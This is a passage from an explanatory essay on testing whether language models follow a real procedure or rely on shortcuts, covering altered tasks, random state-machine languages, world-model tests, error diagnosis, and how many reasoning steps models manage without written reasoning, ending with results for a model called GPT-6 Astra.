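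The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but the top score on the rewritten ones was 48%, by GPT-5. Scores dropped especially sharply for some widely spoken languages, such as by 59 points on a Japanese problem. This suggests that models had been relying on their knowledge of the languages. Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation, because scores fell by a similar amount on five problems that had not yet been published.

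### Does a drop mean the procedure is missing?

People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task, and we don't usually conclude that they never knew the procedure. A person who had memorized Levesque's pamphlet on addition would know how to add, but would fail in base 9 until given a new table of one-digit sums.

Khouja and colleagues compared models with people on six fairly easy problems. They randomly assigned 172 people to the original or a rewritten version of one problem. Rewriting lowered the participants' performance by 5.7%. The models' average score on the same problems fell from 45% to 37%, but reasoning models lost only 5.8%, about the same as people. We can't tell from this experiment how people would cope with the harder problems, but it suggests that part of the models' drop occurs because strange text is harder to work with, not because they can no longer use a memorized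 answer.

A model may also have a suitable method and fail to use it. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied small open models that had learned to reason from the outputs of larger DeepSeek models. Given questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?", these models usually gave a short, direct solution. When made to begin with a word such as "Okay", they tended to reason for longer and check their work, and accuracy rose by up to 60%. One opening word can't teach a model to carry in base 7, so the models must already have been able to do it.

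In Liu and colleagues' tests, the smallest model got only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on its first try, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 tries. There are nearly 600 possible sums, so 32 blind guesses would rarely include the right one, and the model must have had a method that sometimes worked. It never succeeded on base-7 multiplications of seven digits or more.

A drop therefore shows that familiarity contributed to the original score. Familiarity may have replaced the procedure or made it easier to carry out. Wrong answers can help distinguish these two cases. In the base-9 sum 48 + 35, a model that answers 83 has added in base 10, while one that answers 74 has used base 9 but failed to carry.

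### Languages drawn at random

Altered tasks always have a familiar original that can help or mislead a model. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) avoids this by drawing tasks at random. Each task comes from a finite state machine with three states, which reads a string of the letters a, b and c and accepts or rejects it. Of the 78,786 such machines, a few correspond to well-known rules, such as accepting strings with an even number of a's, but most have no familiar description.

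In one task, the model sees a string of 30 letters. Each letter except the last is followed by a 1 if the machine accepts the string up to that point and a 0 if it doesn't, and the model has to predict the final 0 or 1. For the rule about a's, the string "abca" would appear as "a0b0c0a", and the correct answer would be 1. In the other task, the model sees 30 accepted strings and has to complete a new one so that the machine accepts it.

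The researchers compared the models with very simple programs called n-gram predictors. For the first task, a 4-gram predictor looks for earlier occurrences of the prompt's last three characters and copies the character that most often followed them. It doesn't work out the machine's rules or track its state. The table gives the average percentage of right answers, using each model's better result from two basic prompts.

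| Predictor | Final 0 or 1 | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest output, or random letters | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| 4-gram | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| 6-gram | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Search through all three-state machines | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 82.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |

None of the language models matched the 4-gram predictor on either task. The newest was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results don't cover the models of late 2026. On the first task, always giving the most common output scores 68.9%, but copying recent patterns scores 93.5%. Even a score of 93% would therefore be little evidence that a model had worked out the machine.

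The basic prompts didn't mention a machine. When Gupta and colleagues explained the structure and let GPT-5 reason in writing, its score on the first task rose to 96.7%, matching the exhaustive search. GPT-5 could evidently do the necessary reasoning once it knew what kind of rule to look for. On the second task, the best explanation raised its score to 87.5%, still below the 4-gram predictor's.

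One machine shows how partial rules can produce many right answers. The letters "a", "b" and "c" stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the machine outputs 1 if the sum of the string is divisible by 3 and 0 otherwise. In the explanations that the researchers sampled, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stated that "a" never changes the output and that "b" or "c" always changes a 1 to a 0. These rules are correct and are enough to answer about five ninths of the items, on which Claude scored 93.5%. The other items require keeping track of the sum, and Claude scored 43.8% on them, no better than chance. It did not mention a sum or a remainder in any of its 1,000 explanations.

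### How a rule can replace a pattern during training

A network that begins by memorizing patterns may later learn a rule. The best-known example is grokking, or delayed generalization, which Power, Burda and colleagues described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on part of an arithmetic table, such as addition modulo a prime number. The networks soon got every training entry right but still failed on the rest of the table. They began to get the rest right only after far more training on the same entries. Testing the same network at these two stages could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about it. A common explanation is that training penalizes large weights in these networks, and a general rule needs less total weight than a long list of stored answers.

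The amount of data also matters. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), transformers reached 90% accuracy on new numbers only after training on enough different ones, and how many they needed depended on how the numbers were written. For a rule based on 5n + 1, bases 10 and 20 needed the fewest examples. This matched the paper's earlier prediction, which was based on how far carries spread through the digits in each base.

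*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this kind of change in language models. Its main task asks which of two countries is larger. The intended method is to recall both areas and compare them, but a model can use a simpler method, either choosing the country mentioned more often in its training text or always choosing the one in a particular position in the question. If the question names France and then Brazil, choosing the more frequent country or the first one gives France. The correct answer is Brazil, which has about 15 times the area but a third as many mentions in the training text.

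The researchers trained small models, with 163 million weights, on about a billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with different amounts of made-up sentences stating which of two countries is larger. Every 200 training steps, they asked the models which country was larger in every pair, in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from how often each country had appeared so far, its position in the question, and its true area. To see how much the language model relied on each factor, they removed that factor from the statistical model and measured how much worse the predictions became.

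| Comparison sentences in the training text | What the model relied on |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then briefly position, then area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then area within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency stage was almost identical in every case, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. The correct method appeared only when the share of comparison sentences exceeded a threshold somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1%. At 0.01%, each pass through the data contained about 100,000 tokens of comparisons, or roughly 5,000 sentences for 23,220 pairs of countries. Below the threshold, more training only strengthened the habit of choosing by position.

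In ordinary text, a few countries get most of the mentions. Chan and colleagues also selected text that mentioned countries about equally often. With this text, the frequency stage became much weaker and the models learned the correct method sooner. This selection also changed the text's topics, which may have had its own effects.

The models could have passed by memorizing the answer for each pair of countries. To check, the researchers trained a model on data with 1% comparison sentences but left out a fifth of the pairs. The model's choices on those pairs came to depend on area about as strongly as its choices on the others, so it had learned something about each country's size that it could use in new comparisons. We can't tell from its choices alone whether it recalled two areas and compared them or used some other ranking that gives the same results.

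Larger models trained only on ordinary text went through similar stages. The researchers examined copies of OLMo-2, a family of open models, saved at different points in training. On the country question, the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights never got past choosing by position. The 13-billion version began to rely on area after about a trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion.

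The researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter model nine kinds of comparison, each with a "larger" and a "smaller" version of the question. At the earliest checkpoint, name frequency was the main influence in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine "smaller" questions, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the answers can't explain the model's preference for frequent names. Somewhat later, when asked which of two people was born more recently, the model chose the second name in both orders for 72.5% of pairs. A model that always chooses the second name scores 50% if the tester asks each question in both orders, but it scores much higher if the tester uses only one order and the right answer usually comes second.

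The old heuristics partly persisted after a model had learned the correct method. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was the one they had seen more often.

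## Which further comparisons separate a procedure from its rivals?

An accuracy score treats each item separately and counts all wrong answers the same. A tester can learn more by choosing items to compare with one another and by looking at what the wrong answers are. Examples include changing the sampling method, renaming the symbols and measuring a shortcut rate. Several other comparisons also use only the model's answers and ignore its explanation.

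### Items longer than the examples

Testers can train a model on short items, or show it short worked examples, and then give it longer items to check whether it relies on stored answers, which rarely help on items much longer than any the model has seen. However, a table of one-step results works for a register item of any length.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested language models on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about rearranging blocks. In their simplest version, all the blocks start unstacked and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The solver finds the bottom block and then adds the others in the order listed. The worked examples in the prompt had two or three blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20. The table gives the percentage of the 261 test problems that each model solved with no examples and with each of two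 kinds of worked example.

| Method shown in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Put every block on the table, then rebuild | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Build one stack from the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Both methods work for any number of blocks, but accuracy fell steeply once the stacks were more than a few blocks taller than those in the examples. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched the pattern of the examples and did not learn a general procedure. They also argue that only the narrowest prompts help much. The table supports this less clearly, since GPT-4 lost only eight points with the more general method and Claude 3 Opus did better with it.

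GPT-4-Turbo did much better on longer series of coin flips. The prompt says who flips a coin and who doesn't, and the model has to say whether the coin is still heads up. With worked examples, the model made no mistakes on up to four steps, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until 31 steps. But this task needs little more than counting the flips. When the task was to join the last letters of the words in a list, the answers for longer lists tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number.

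Scores might fall on long items only because small errors add up. To check this, Stechly and colleagues used expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 one-step problems can occur, and all five models they tried got every one right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions, so the researchers ruled out accumulating errors as the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because simplifying a long expression also requires finding the innermost brackets and copying everything else correctly, which the 118 problems don't test.

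Later results depend heavily on the model and the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's long error-free runs in L0-Bench show that the 2024 scores can't be used to judge newer models, but frontier models in 2026 still failed StateBench's longest modular items. Results also depend on how a model works through the problem. Yang and colleagues' recursive model stayed accurate far beyond its training length, while ordinary chain of thought in their tests did not.

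A model can also fail on long items even after it has learned the rule. A transformer reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so it needs a position encoding, which is information about each token's place in the sequence. If a network has trained only on items of up to 100 tokens, it has not been trained to use position 150. It may pick out the wrong instruction there, even though it would have applied the right one correctly. A tester who controls the training can start short items at random positions, so that no position in the long test is new. If that restores the accuracy, unfamiliar positions probably caused the failures.

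A model that succeeds on much longer items can't be relying on stored answers, familiar fragments or rules that work only at the training lengths. It could still be using another exact method, such as merging instructions, or a rule that fails at some greater length.

### Pairs that differ in one early step

In another comparison, the tester changes one early step and leaves the rest of the item alone. Take "start at 3, add 4, double, add 9, double", where the register keeps only the last digit after each step. Replacing "add 4" with "add 5" changes the answer from 6 to 0. Replacing it with "add 9" leaves the answer at 6, because the register then holds 2 instead of 7, and doubling either one gives 4.

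| Strategy | Add 4 | Add 5 | Add 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply every instruction | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Skip the first instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip the doublings | 6 | 7 | 1 |

A model that skips the first instruction gets the "add 5" item right by luck, and one that skips the doublings gets the "add 4" item right. Neither gets both, so the tester should give credit only when both answers in a pair are right. A changed answer isn't enough, since a model that skips the doublings also changes its answer. The "add 9" item identifies a model that gives a new answer whenever the wording changes.

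Pairs are most useful for true-or-false tasks, where a crude rival can score well on items marked separately. BERT, for example, used the number of rules in a logic puzzle to guess whether a conclusion followed. A tester could change one condition in one rule so that the conclusion no longer follows, without changing the number of facts, rules or conditions. A model that relies on those numbers gives the same answer to both puzzles, so it never gets both right. Guessing at random on each puzzle would get a quarter of the pairs right on average.

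Some models choose their words partly at random, so they may give different answers to exactly the same item. The tester needs to measure how often this happens before attributing a changed answer to the altered step.

Passing many pairs rules out any rival that ignores the altered steps or uses only features the paired items share. It can't rule out a merged formula such as 4x + 4a + 2b, which also accounts for the first addition.

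### Different histories that lead to the same state

The register holds 7 after both "start at 3, add 4" and "start at 1, add 6". If the same instructions follow, the two items must have the same answer, because only the digit carries forward. Histories that leave different digits must give different answers for some continuations, but not all, because doubling can make the digits equal.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned these requirements into two tests. Both compare the continuations a model allows after two histories. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, which they set at 1%.

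The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The model should allow the same continuations after both, and the score is the share of pairs for which it does. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. A separating continuation is one that the rules allow after the first history but not the second, and that has no shorter separating continuation at its start. One of the scores is

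distinction recall = (true separating continuations that the model also allows only after the first history) / (all true separating continuations)

The other, distinction precision, is the share of the model's own separating continuations that really do separate the two states.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why checking only the next step is not enough. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, but its distinction recall is zero.

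In the main experiment, transformers learned from routes between intersections in Manhattan. Each route began with a starting point and a destination, followed by compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks. The state is the current intersection and the destination. The table gives percentages. Its last two columns show the share of routes that were valid when random legal turns replaced some of the model's choices.

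| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction recall | Distinction precision | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 69 | 8 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100 | 5 | 24 | 37 | 52 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The values in the first column are rounded, since no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The other tests suggest that it had learned a great deal about typical routes but much less about which location a route had reached. Without those tests, its results could be mistaken for evidence that it had learned the map and a way of searching it.

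The detour results support the same point with ordinary answers. Routes in the training data averaged about 41 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes would include at least one. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

A model with the right map might still make occasional mistakes in reading it. To test whether this was true of the random-walk model, Vafa and colleagues drew a street map from its routes. They then added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's, and drew a second map from those. The second map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan. The model's map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets, so random mistakes don't explain its errors.

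Language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models on this compression test, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 53%. However, solving a finished puzzle is a different task from judging which clues could come next, so GPT-4 may have had a sound method for solving the puzzles but not for judging further clues.

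The compression test is also strict. If a model gives a legal turn a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another, the pair counts as a failure, even if the model's first choice is the same both times. The random-walk model failed half of the compression pairs but still completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were open to detours. A low compression score therefore doesn't always mean the answers will be wrong.

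Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticize the need to choose a threshold. They look only at the model's top choice. They trained 24 small transformers on chess games and had each play against a program that tried, using only legal moves, to lead the model into an illegal one. The table gives the share of attempts in which a model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move.

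| How the opponent chose its moves | Attempts with an illegal move by the model |
|---|---|
| The legal move that the model thought likeliest | 17.2% |
| A random legal move | 67.3% |
| The move after which the model gave an illegal reply the highest probability | 97.2% |

All 24 models made illegal moves. The search in effect looks automatically for items that separate a procedure from its rivals, and it can find faults no one has anticipated. However, Balogh and Jelasity count an attempt as successful after one illegal move, so a model that knew the rules but occasionally made a mistake would also fail.

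Tests based on histories rule out rivals that depend on how an item reached its current state, such as memorizing common routes or copying recent steps. They can't distinguish between two exact methods, because both treat equal states the same way.

### Diagnosing a procedure from wrong answers

Wrong answers can reveal more than right ones, because different faulty procedures often produce different mistakes. Brown and Burton (1978) used this idea to study how children subtract. They wrote the correct procedure as a formal program and made small changes to it, which they called "bugs", until it gave the same wrong answers as the child. One such change was deleting a rule. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that the altered program matches the child's answers digit for digit if the child makes no careless slips.

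One common bug in children's subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. In 81 − 38, a child should borrow from the 8, subtract 8 from 11 to get 3, and then subtract 3 from 7 to get 4, which makes 43. A child with the bug takes 1 from 8 in the ones column to get 7 and 3 from 8 in the tens column to get 5, which makes 57. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) includes this example in a long list of bugs, several of which give other answers to the same problem.

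| Procedure | 81 − 38 |
|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 43 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 57 |
| Add ten to the 1, but don't reduce the 8 | 53 |
| Write 0 whenever a column needs borrowing | 50 |
| Reduce the 8, but turn the 1 into 10 instead of 11 | 42 |
| Reduce the 8, then write 0 in the ones column | 40 |

The problem 87 − 34 would not reveal any of these bugs, because it needs no borrowing and they all give the correct answer, 53. When Brown and VanLehn say that a child has a bug, they are predicting which problems the child will get wrong and every digit of the wrong answers. They accept a diagnosis only if it accounts for a whole test.

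Answers that look random and are usually wrong can still come from a consistent procedure, which an accuracy score would not reveal. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was erratic. He answered 2975 + 1828 with 3191. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote the digit he should have carried and ignored the other one. So 5 + 8 = 13 gave him a 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gave another 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. He made the same mistake in multiplication.

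A diagnosis that fits the first few answers can still be mistaken. Brown and colleagues built a game in which teachers set problems for a simulated student and tried to identify its bug. In one game, the student answered 13 to 17 + 5. The teachers decided that when a column came to ten or more, the student added the two digits of the result, so that 12 became 3 and the answer was 13. But their rule predicts 51 for 21 + 39, and the student answered 15. Adding up every digit in the problem fits both answers, since 1 + 7 + 5 = 13 and 2 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 15. More problems like 17 + 5 would not have revealed the mistake, but 21 + 39 did because the two rules give different answers to it.

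Short examples can also teach a faulty rule. The textbooks that VanLehn examined introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. Some children later always borrowed from the leftmost column, and so calculated 365 − 109 as 166 instead of 256. A test with only two-column problems would not distinguish them from children who had learned the correct rule.

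By 1987, researchers had applied an automatic version of the method to the work of thousands of children and found 76 subtraction bugs. VanLehn warns that a bug describes a pattern of errors but doesn't explain it. Children sometimes switched from one bug to another in the middle of a test. In VanLehn's account, such a child has an incomplete procedure, gets stuck at the same place each time and finds different ways around it.

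The same method works for a language model that solves register items. If the model's wrong digits were random, each would match a particular rival's wrong digit about one time in nine, so five matches in a row would happen by chance only once in 59,000 tries. A shortcut rate applies this reasoning to one rival named in advance. A tester who searches 76 rivals for one that fits should expect such a coincidence about once in 780 tests, so they should confirm the result on new items.

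### Writing programs that reproduce errors

Brown and Burton had to work out possible bugs by hand. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do this in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They studied errors on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver is given a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule linking the grids in each pair, and applies it to a new grid.

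For each wrong grid, the language model receives a correct program for the puzzle and suggests up to eight changed lines that might produce the error. A computer runs the changed program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong grid, though up to two cells may differ on larger grids. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to color the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most common human error matches the output of a program that colors the rightmost shape red, a rule that works for the first two examples but fails for the third.

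The method reproduced 49% of the 7,402 human errors in the study. It also reproduced errors by two open reasoning models: 51.5% of those by Qwen3.5-27B, and 54% to 63% of those by GPT-OSS-120B, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. Both people and models often used the right operation on the wrong feature, as in the rightmost-shape example.

The programs that reproduced errors were usually shorter than the correct ones. Changing lines in this way tends to shorten a program anyway, so LeGris and colleagues also asked for control programs that reproduced the correct grid. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, programs for human errors were 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% for the controls. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference from the controls was 18.6% with a lot of reasoning and 29.3% with little. Models that reason less therefore seem to use simpler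 rules.

About 1.7% of the human errors that the method reproduced, and 6.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's, came from programs that were right on every example in the puzzle. A person who used such a rule had found a reasonable answer that the designer didn't intend, so diagnosing errors can reveal faults in the task as well as in the solver.

A program that reproduces an error may not be the one the solver used. LeGris and colleagues tested this with 148 errors they created by changing correct programs. Their method, allowed up to three edits, reproduced all but one of the wrong grids, but it recovered the original faulty program only about two-thirds of the time. For the other grids it reproduced, it found a different program with the same output. For real errors, the median number of matching programs was two.

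Each program also has to reproduce only one wrong grid. A grid has many cells, so an accidental match is unlikely, but matching one grid is a weaker test than predicting a child's answers to a whole page of new problems. The method also fails on about half of all errors, and it can miss rules more complicated than the correct one because it replaces lines but doesn't add any.

Diagnosing a model's errors can provide strong evidence that it used a particular rival rather than the reference procedure on the items it got wrong. But a model that is nearly always right makes few errors to diagnose, and it may have used a different method to reach its right answers.

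### Does the cost grow with the number of steps?

A tester can compare how many tokens a model writes before its answer on short and long items, without relying on the model's explanation. A model that works through the register in writing, one instruction at a time, should write about twice as many tokens for an item with 40 instructions as for one with 20, while a model that recalls a stored answer should write about the same number for both.

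The amount of work a model does can sometimes separate methods that always give the same answer. Suppose the register also has a reset instruction, "set to 5", and two items each have 20 instructions. The only reset is the third instruction in one item and the eighteenth in the other. A model that carries out every instruction should write about the same amount for both items. A model that finds the reset and starts there should write much less for the second.

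The length of a model's intermediate text is still weaker evidence than its answers. A longer item gives the model more to restate and check, so the text may grow even if the answer doesn't depend on it, as Boppana and colleagues' early-stopping tests suggest. A model may also carry out several steps within one forward pass, or write several tokens for one step. The comparison can't be made for a model that must answer immediately, because it writes no intermediate text.

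The amount of text a model writes also depends on settings unrelated to the item. LeGris and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B the same 400 puzzles at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes. It solved 25% at the lowest level and 72% at the highest. They also mention earlier research in which models used more reasoning tokens on ARC puzzles that took people longer. That correlation suggests that people and models find some of the same puzzles demanding, but they could still follow quite different steps.

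## How many steps can models carry out without writing them down?

Tests that forbid written reasoning measure how many steps a network can carry out internally when each step depends on the one before. Some researchers count the facts looked up one after another, some count arithmetic operations, and others use the time a person would need, in minutes.

### Two facts in a row

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model can recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Lennon married Yoko Ono. Researchers call each of these lookups a hop. But a lot of text mentions Ono near *Imagine*, so a model could also associate the song directly with her name, without first recalling Lennon.

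Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, removed that possibility by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts in every pair, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so that the models could practice combining facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs. No training text directly linked the people in those questions to their spouses' birthplaces, so a score above chance would be strong evidence that a model had first identified the spouse.

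The models recalled the individual facts and could generally combine them in writing. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. The two open models gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from a different test question, so they weren't narrowly missing the answer.

One possible cause is the order in which a network stores facts, because a forward pass goes through the layers in sequence. If a model stores Russ's marriage in a later layer than Hay's birthplace, it finds Hay too late to look up the city. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would still be in a usable order, and accuracy would be near 50% rather than near chance. The researchers still tested the idea by training Llama's early layers on the marriages and its middle layers on the birthplaces, and accuracy stayed near chance. They also trained the network to represent the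 spouse partway through the pass, which worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

When both facts appeared in the same training document, Llama did answer some of the combined questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues count this as two-hop reasoning, but their tentative explanation suggests something simpler. A model learns to predict each token from all the earlier ones, so a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing also trains it to predict Showing from Russ. When the facts are in separate documents, it learns to predict only Hay from Russ. A model trained on both facts together may therefore have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing and skipped the middle step, just as a model could with *Imagine*. A tester who uses real facts usually can't tell which of them appeared together in training.

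Llama also had some success without extra training when the prompt listed the two facts mixed in random order with those of ten other pairs. This is better evidence that the model joins facts, because it had never learned a link between the names. But the task is also easier, because the model doesn't have to recall anything from its weights.

The strongest positive result came from combining invented facts with real ones. For example, the researchers taught Llama that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. No text connects this fictional person to Scala's creator, and her name gives no clue to the language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model got over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones right, and it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly without written steps.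 A few items may be weaker evidence. In another example, Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth is Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could link the name to Finland without the invented fact.

It's unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. Networks may represent facts from pretraining differently from facts they learn in later training, but Balesni and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why a model can join one of each. They suggest that joining two invented facts may fail because a network represents Hay one way when it has to output the name and another way when it uses the name to look something up. Written steps would avoid the mismatch, because the model reads the name back in as input. Since Llama could join an invented fact to a real one, the failure with two invented facts doesn't show a general limit on what models can join internally.

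### Longer chains and filler tokens

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote questions that combine only real facts, but in unlikely ways. One question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Greenblatt chose questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Where possible, he avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which appear so often beside a name that a model hardly needs to look up who is meant.

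Filler tokens are extra text with no useful content. In these tests, they were a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without them.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 managed 9.7% and 3.9% at best. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

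In Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiments, replacing the written reasoning with dots didn't help, so the ability to use filler seems recent. The network processes the extra tokens through the same layers as the question, which probably gives it more room to recall facts and hold results. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. Neither method adds layers, so the extra computation happens mostly in parallel.

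The number of hops is only a rough measure of difficulty. When Greenblatt used better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's two-hop score with filler rose from 31% to 52%. When the prompt contained a table of answers for every hop, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, provided the prompt repeated the material. Recalling facts was evidently a large part of the difficulty, so a low score on questions about the world doesn't mean that a model can carry out only two steps of any kind.

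The Gemini scores are also less certain than the others. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt started the answer for it and marked a response wrong if it came back with reasoning. The model might still occasionally have reasoned in text that the provider didn't return.

### Human time as a measure

The post *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, compares very different tasks on one scale, the time they take people. It summarizes *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper that tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other subjects. The prompts and output formats stop the models from reasoning in writing before they answer.

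A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to solve tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The researchers estimated it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human solving time and finding where the curve crosses 50%. They used measured human times for some questions and Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for the rest.

Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. This horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). An earlier study of software tasks had found a doubling time of 182 days for models that could write out their reasoning, so most of the recent progress had come from the text that models write before answering. Ward and colleagues projected that the horizon without written reasoning would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

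Another measure of difficulty is the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to reach a right answer in eight attempts. On this scale, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens. The measure doesn't depend on guesses about people, but it leaves out the questions o3-mini never solved, and o3-mini may have written more than the task required.

Neither scale measures the number of steps. A person might spend three minutes on 30 easy sums that a network can do all at once, or on a fact that a network remembers. Ward and colleagues included many questions that need reasoning, but they acknowledge that factual recall contributes to the result.

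### GPT-6 Astra

The trend lasted only a few months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better without written reasoning than earlier models had. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of them and scored at least 98% on ten. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

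| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following up to ten lookups in a row | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Predicting the results of software tests | 54 | 98 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Astra had a new system prompt that told it not to plan or use scratch space, and it answered each question once, while GPT-5.5 answered each one eight times. These differences are unlikely to explain a 50-point gap, and the API reported no reasoning tokens for Astra.

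Astra's time horizon is much less certain than its raw scores. Locating the halfway point of the curve requires tasks long enough for the model to fail, but Astra did so well on the existing tasks that the curve was nearly flat. The median estimate was 7.2 hours, with a lower limit of 13 minutes and an upper limit longer than any task in the suite. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. This lowered the median to 23 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The researchers themselves thought the horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

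They defend the assumption by saying that Astra already does badly on short puzzles such as KenKen, so it would probably fail at longer versions. But the answer depends heavily on how many imaginary benchmarks they add. The median is more than an hour if they add one, and can fall to 13 minutes if they add 20. Estimates for individual real benchmarks range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage. A single figure for "how long Astra can think" leaves out most of this variation, so the scores on separate tasks are better evidence of what it can do.

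Subramani at first suspected that Astra had trained on the mathematics problems in the earlier tests. To check, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, most of them chains of facts, and gave each to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

One question comes in several lengths. In the shortest version, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description of the city, which the model has to identify first.

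| Starting point | Steps before Belgrade | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | None | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | Find the capital farthest downstream | 70% | 0% |
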